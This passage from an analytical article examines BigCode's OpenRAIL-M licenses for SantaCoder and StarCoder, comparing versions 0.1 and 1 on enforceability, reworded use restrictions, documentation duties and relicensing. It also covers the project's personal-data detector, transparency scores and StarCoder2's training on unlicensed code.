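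The malware ban would probably pass this test. The ban on disparaging others and the medical ban, which has no exception for supervised use, look harder to defend as proportionate, so v0.1 as a whole might well fail. The question hardly matters for SantaCoder itself, because its training took about a fiftieth of the 10^23 operations that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as the usual sign of a general-purpose model. The Commission notes that its guidelines are not legally binding.

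### Whether anyone can enforce it

The legal weakness of v0.1 starts with the model weights. A copyright license works because copying without permission would be illegal, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that US copyright law probably doesn't cover weights. Copyright requires a human author, and an automated training process sets the weights. Weights are also functional, like a method of operation, which copyright law excludes. Compiled software is just as unreadable, but copyright protects it because it derives from code that a person wrote.

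A developer could instead claim copyright in the selection of training data. BigCode has a slightly better case than most developers, because it chose and tested its filters carefully. But it doesn't own the underlying code, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that a right in a dataset would extend to a model trained on it.

Without copyright, BigCode would have to rely on contract law, and the license's clause that keeps the restrictions in force if the grants fail seems designed for this. But some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright leaves free to copy. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so a person who gets SantaCoder from a third party that left out the terms may not be bound by them. This argument seems strong, but no court has tested it on a license of this kind, and it applies mainly to the United States.

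Supporters reply that a license can work without a lawsuit. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion and regards the restrictions as a deterrent because enforcement is always possible. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can deter people, but thinks a stronger license would have required developers to enforce their terms and given victims a clear right to sue. He says the license "feels more acknowledgment than battle cry". Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly. Such bans would also bind people who never agreed to a license.

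BigCode is not known to have enforced the v0.1 license. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, even though people had openly used image models such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, sued website operators over such images. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) still described these clauses as untested in court and called tools for detecting violations "severely lacking", since a scan can show that a program contains a model but not what people do with it.

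Developers adopted such licenses despite the lack of enforcement. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted RAIL licenses on Hugging Face. The share of licensed models using them rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 models) in January 2024. By 2025 the share was 12.1%, against 61.5% for open-source licenses. The number of RAIL-licensed models had roughly doubled, to nearly 80,000, but open-source licenses had grown much faster. The 2025 count also used a broader definition of RAIL, so the true fall in share may be larger. Some developers dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek, for example, put them on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license.

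Developers also often neglect the duty to pass restrictions on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2025) traced licenses across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms 35.5% of the time by choosing a permissive license. The figure covers restrictive licenses of every kind, but clause 4 of v0.1 is meant to prevent this failure. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) therefore advises rights holders who need compliance to add a separate contract or require people to request access before downloading the model.

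## The 2023 license and the StarCoder documents

BigCode released StarCoder on 4 May 2023 under a rewritten license, BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1. People must tick a box accepting the license before they can download the model. BigCode reused whole passages from SantaCoder's model card in StarCoder's, and later moved SantaCoder to the new license.

### What the two cards share

| Passage | SantaCoder | StarCoder |
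|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | The Stack v1.1, "which excluded opt-out requests" | The Stack v1.2, "with opt-out requests excluded" |
| Intended use | Not an instruction model; write comments or function headers | Same opening, but different advice |
| Attribution | Warning about copied code, link to a search index | Identical |
| Limitations | Four sentences | The same four, lightly edited, and two more |
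| License | v0.1 at release, v1 now | v1, with an address for appeals |
| Before download | Nothing | A box to tick |

The attribution passages in the two cards match down to a spelling mistake, with both offering a search index "that let's you search" the training data. StarCoder's card doesn't mention SantaCoder, so the borrowing is an inference, but a safe one, especially since Leandro von Werra worked on both cards. BigCode did document some other reuse. Li and colleagues write that they removed near-duplicates with SantaCoder's method and used the 400 files marked up for SantaCoder to help train a new detector of personal data.

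Under "Intended use", BigCode kept the warning that requests in plain English work badly, but it now points users to the Tech Assistant prompt. This is a long series of sample conversations that a user puts before a question so that the model continues in the same style. BigCode says the prompt turns StarCoder into "a capable technical assistant".

StarCoder's model card reuses wording from SantaCoder's and keeps its weaknesses. The opt-out line still has no cut-off date. The warning about bugs and exploits is as general as before, although Li and colleagues had better evidence this time from a security benchmark, which readers must follow a new link to the paper to find. The limitations section also describes the model as trained on more than 80 programming languages, but doesn't mention how uneven the results are. On HumanEval problems, StarCoder's first attempt is right 34% of the time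 in Python, 1.2% in Ruby and 0.07% in Racket. Those figures appear only in the card's list of scores.

BigCode also added a sentence saying that no mechanism exists to detect content the model has generated. This is awkward because the license requires people to label such content when they publish it.

People with a harmless but forbidden use can write to the appeals address, though neither the card nor the license explains who decides an appeal or on what grounds. The tick box probably matters more, because it gives BigCode evidence that users agreed to the terms. SantaCoder's card has no such box, though it now names the same license.

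### What changed in the license

BigCode's list of changes in v1 doesn't reliably show what changed since the interim v0.1, because it compares v1 with BigScience's August 2022 license. For example, it includes the malware ban, which was already in v0.1.

The main change is in how the use restrictions reach later users. Under v0.1, anyone who passed on the model had to write the restrictions into their own terms as an enforceable provision. Paragraph 5.1 of v1, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, lets them either include the original conditions and restrictions or write "similar" ones that "accomplish the same purpose". It also drops the word "enforceable" from this requirement.

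Attachment A still contains 14 restrictions, but BigCode reworded several of them, mostly in the user's favor:

| Subject | v0.1 | v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Forbidden even if unintended | Forbidden if intended |
| Personal information | Forbidden if it can be used to harm someone | Forbidden if the purpose is to harm others |
| Medical advice | Forbidden | Forbidden if meant to replace professional advice |
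| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | No producing information for these uses | No fully automated decisions |
| Automated decisions that create binding obligations | Forbidden | Allowed if users disclose that a machine created the obligation |

The change on discrimination is the most serious. Suppose a company uses a fine-tuned model to rank job applicants, and the model ranks women lower although nobody intended this. The company would have violated v0.1, but it probably complies with v1 unless the ranking is also illegal, since the first restriction forbids breaking the law. The medical change is easier to defend because it allows tools that doctors supervise.

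v1 is broader in one respect. Under v0.1, a model trained on SantaCoder's output was a derivative only if its developer aimed for similar performance. v1's definition of a modification covers any model "created or initialized by transfer of patterns" from the weights or the output, whatever the developer's aim. BigCode's example is a model trained on synthetic data that StarCoder generated. A model whose GitHub training data happens to include some code generated by StarCoder is presumably still outside the definition, but the new wording makes this less clear.

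### Why companies might prefer it

Li and colleagues call the new license "more commercially viable". BigCode explains this with the example of a company that fine-tunes a model and sells it as a coding assistant. The company's contracts may already contain similar restrictions in its own words, and it would rather use those than attach BigCode's list to every agreement. Under the new license, it can even put the restrictions in its product documentation, as long as the contract requires customers to follow it.

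This saves legal work but makes the restrictions less uniform. If the company's standard terms only forbid breaking the law and harming others, they probably cover malware but not the duty to label published machine-written code, so they don't meet the license's requirements. Someone has to notice the gap, which is harder when several companies in a row have each paraphrased the previous one's terms. The license offers some protection by requiring that every recipient still get a copy of the original agreement, so the company can't leave BigCode's text out of its paperwork.

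Other changes probably helped too. In v0.1, BigCode reserved the right to update the model or modify its output, which a company with paying customers would be unlikely to want. In v1, it kept only the right to restrict use that violates the license.

### The documentation duty

Under v0.1, a distributor could pass on the model without its card. Paragraph 5.2 of v1 requires distributors to keep all "Explanatory Documentation", such as model cards, and anyone who shares a modified model must add documentation "of the same or better quality" describing the changes. The license also states that it does not cover this documentation, so it gives distributors no permission to copy the text they must keep.

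BigCode interprets the duty quite strictly. The card of a fine-tuned StarCoder must have the same sections as the original, be about as accurate, and explain what the developer changed. A bank that trains StarCoder on its own code and shares the result would need to describe the new model's intended use and limitations, keep the attribution warning, and give training details comparable to BigCode's. StarCoder's card lists the number of tokens, the hardware, the training time and the total number of operations. The bank could provide this information in a paper or technical specification instead of a model card, because BigCode accepts those too.

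The license only requires documentation as good as the original card. StarCoder's card doesn't report how well BigCode removed personal data, so the bank doesn't have to report this either. A developer who fine-tunes SantaCoder has to match a four-sentence limitations section. BigCode's training figures for StarCoder are also slightly inconsistent. It gives the training time as 24 days on 512 GPUs, or about 295,000 GPU-hours, but reports 320,256 GPU-hours for the main training run alone.

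The duty is also vague for online services. The license counts hosting a model as sharing it, but it only tells the host to "retain" the documentation and doesn't require the host to show it to customers. BigCode says the documentation should inform the public, which suggests a company should publish it. A company that kept the card in an internal folder could still argue it had followed the wording.

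### SantaCoder moves to the new license

Von Werra changed SantaCoder's license label from "openrail" to "bigcode-openrail-m" in one edit and the card's license sentence in the next. Both edits are titled "Update README.md" and have no explanation. The sentence is now the same as the one in StarCoder's card, so this time the text went from the newer card to the older one. The edits did not add the line about appeals from StarCoder's card.

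BigCode almost certainly relicensed SantaCoder between May and about October 2023, judging by the new license's date and the order of the edits. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools dates the license to 4 May 2023 in its entry *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*. Both edits came after a change that olivierdehaene (2023) proposed on 3 April in *Activate inference API*, and before Loubna Ben Allal's note on the fill-in-the-middle markers. That note followed a discussion, *Token inconsistency with Starcoder*, which yuryya had started by October 2023.

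The weights have not changed, but anyone who downloads them today gets them under v1. Those who downloaded them in December 2022 received permanent rights under v0.1 and can presumably still rely on those rights.

BigCode also publishes a converted copy, gpt_bigcode-santacoder, which works with newer versions of Hugging Face's software. On the copy's card, BigCode describes it as "the same model" and links to the main card for full documentation. In July 2025, however, the copy's card still listed v0.1 of the license, while the main card listed v1. Most users can avoid the problem by complying with both, which means following v0.1's stricter restrictions and v1's documentation duty. A hospital that wants to rely on v1's new medical wording should download the main version.

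### Two models that test the duty

BigCode trained SantaCoderPack from scratch on records of code changes, using SantaCoder's architecture but none of its weights. It chose the same license for the new model, whose card, *santacoderpack / README.md* (2023), dates from August 2023 and has the v1 label. The license covers weights and excludes source code, so SantaCoderPack is probably not a modification of SantaCoder. If it isn't, paragraph 5.2 imposes no requirements on its card in relation to SantaCoder's.

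WizardCoder is a real derivative that researchers at Microsoft and their collaborators made in 2023 by training StarCoder further on programming instructions. It was labeled with BigCode's license, which allows commercial use, but a disclaimer limited the model to academic research. Either position could comply with v1, because people who share a modified model may choose any license that doesn't contradict the use restrictions, including one that forbids commercial use. But because the researchers published both, a company could not tell from the documents whether it was allowed to use WizardCoder in a product, whereas StarCoder's card makes its license clear. On BigCode's reading of "same or better quality", this was a failure of documentation, and nobody seems to have been responsible for catching it.

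### The Governance Card and the personal data detector

Hughes and colleagues wrote the Governance Card to describe how BigCode ran the SantaCoder and StarCoder work, which a model card has little room for. It covers who made decisions, what the work cost and how BigCode handled consent and privacy. By May 2023 the project had 675 participants from 62 countries, under a steering committee led by Harm de Vries and von Werra. Employees of the two companies did the equivalent of six full-time jobs, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers contributed at least as much time. Training StarCoderBase, which BigCode then trained further on Python to make StarCoder, emitted about 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 100 times as much as SantaCoder's final run.

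The largest improvement in the data work was to the detector of personal data. SantaCoder's test set had contained only 34 secret keys. For StarCoder, Hugging Face paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries a total of $39,000 to label personal data in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. They found 22,950 items, including names, email addresses and passwords. Li and colleagues chose about 5,100 of the files at random so that the set would also include items the existing tools miss.

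They then trained a small language model to detect these items. The training files still contained only 171 keys, so the team used two models trained on SantaCoder's 400 files to label another 18,000 files, and trained the detector on those labels first. This raised the share of keys it found from 53% to 81%.

| Method | Emails (precision / recall) | IP addresses (precision / recall) | Keys (precision / recall) |
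|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder's tools, with a better email search | 96% / 97% | 71% / 88% | 4% / 49% |
| StarCoder's detector | 98% / 99% | 90% / 94% | 62% / 81% |

The 49% is in line with SantaCoder's own test, but the 4% is surprising because precision in that test was almost 80%. Li and colleagues found that the old key detector raised many false alarms in languages such as Go and C#, which SantaCoder did not use, so the detector's precision on SantaCoder's three languages may have been much higher.

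Hughes and colleagues summarize the new detector as reaching an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 90%. That figure is fair for email and IP addresses, but the score for keys is 70%, and the detector still misses about one key in five. The team did not redact usernames because the detector was too unreliable on them.

### A high score for transparency

These documents helped StarCoder score well in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere rate developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. StarCoder scored 85 in May 2024, the highest of the 14 developers assessed. Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024) gives it all 19 points for data, data labor and data access. Four of the 19 answers cite the Governance Card, and none cites the model card.

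StarCoder was unusually open for its time, but the index rewards disclosure more than accuracy, so the score doesn't mean that someone had checked every figure. StarCoder got a point for the statement that its development took 11,208 hours, or more than 15 months, but Li and colleagues report in the model card that this is the number of GPU-hours BigCode spent on the final Python training. The answer on personal data also lists IDs among the items the detector finds, although the team had dropped that category because the crowd workers' labels were too unreliable.

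### StarCoder2 and unlicensed code

BigCode released StarCoder2 in February 2024, again under the v1 license. The models have 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, and BigCode trained them on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens. The training data came from The Stack v2 and included code with no license, as BigCode discloses in the attribution section of the StarCoder2 card.

The rest of that section still follows SantaCoder's wording, which doesn't account for unlicensed code. BigCode tells users that the model may reproduce training code and that they must respect the code's license. For an MIT file, a user can find the source and add the notice, but an unlicensed file has no terms to follow. The user would have to ask the author for permission or discard the code, and the card doesn't explain this.

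The developer arborelia complained about this kind of code in a post that also accused Hugging Face of ignoring opt-outs. The lookup tool showed that arborelia's repositories were in version 2.0.1 of the dataset and that BigCode had removed them from version 2.1. But Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, and BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on it. Arborelia demanded that Hugging Face stop distributing both The Stack v2 and StarCoder2. The post was on the page of the original StarCoder, which BigCode had trained on version 1.2, so some of the intended readers may not have seen it. Nobody had replied there by September 2025.

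Arborelia's strongest point is that the duty to switch to newer versions of The Stack has little effect if the old one remains available. The accusation that building the dataset was illegal is harder to assess, because the law on training with copyrighted code is unsettled.

In April 2024, BigCode released a version of StarCoder2 trained to follow instructions. As of December 2026, BigCode appears not to have released a successor to StarCoder2 under the v1 license.
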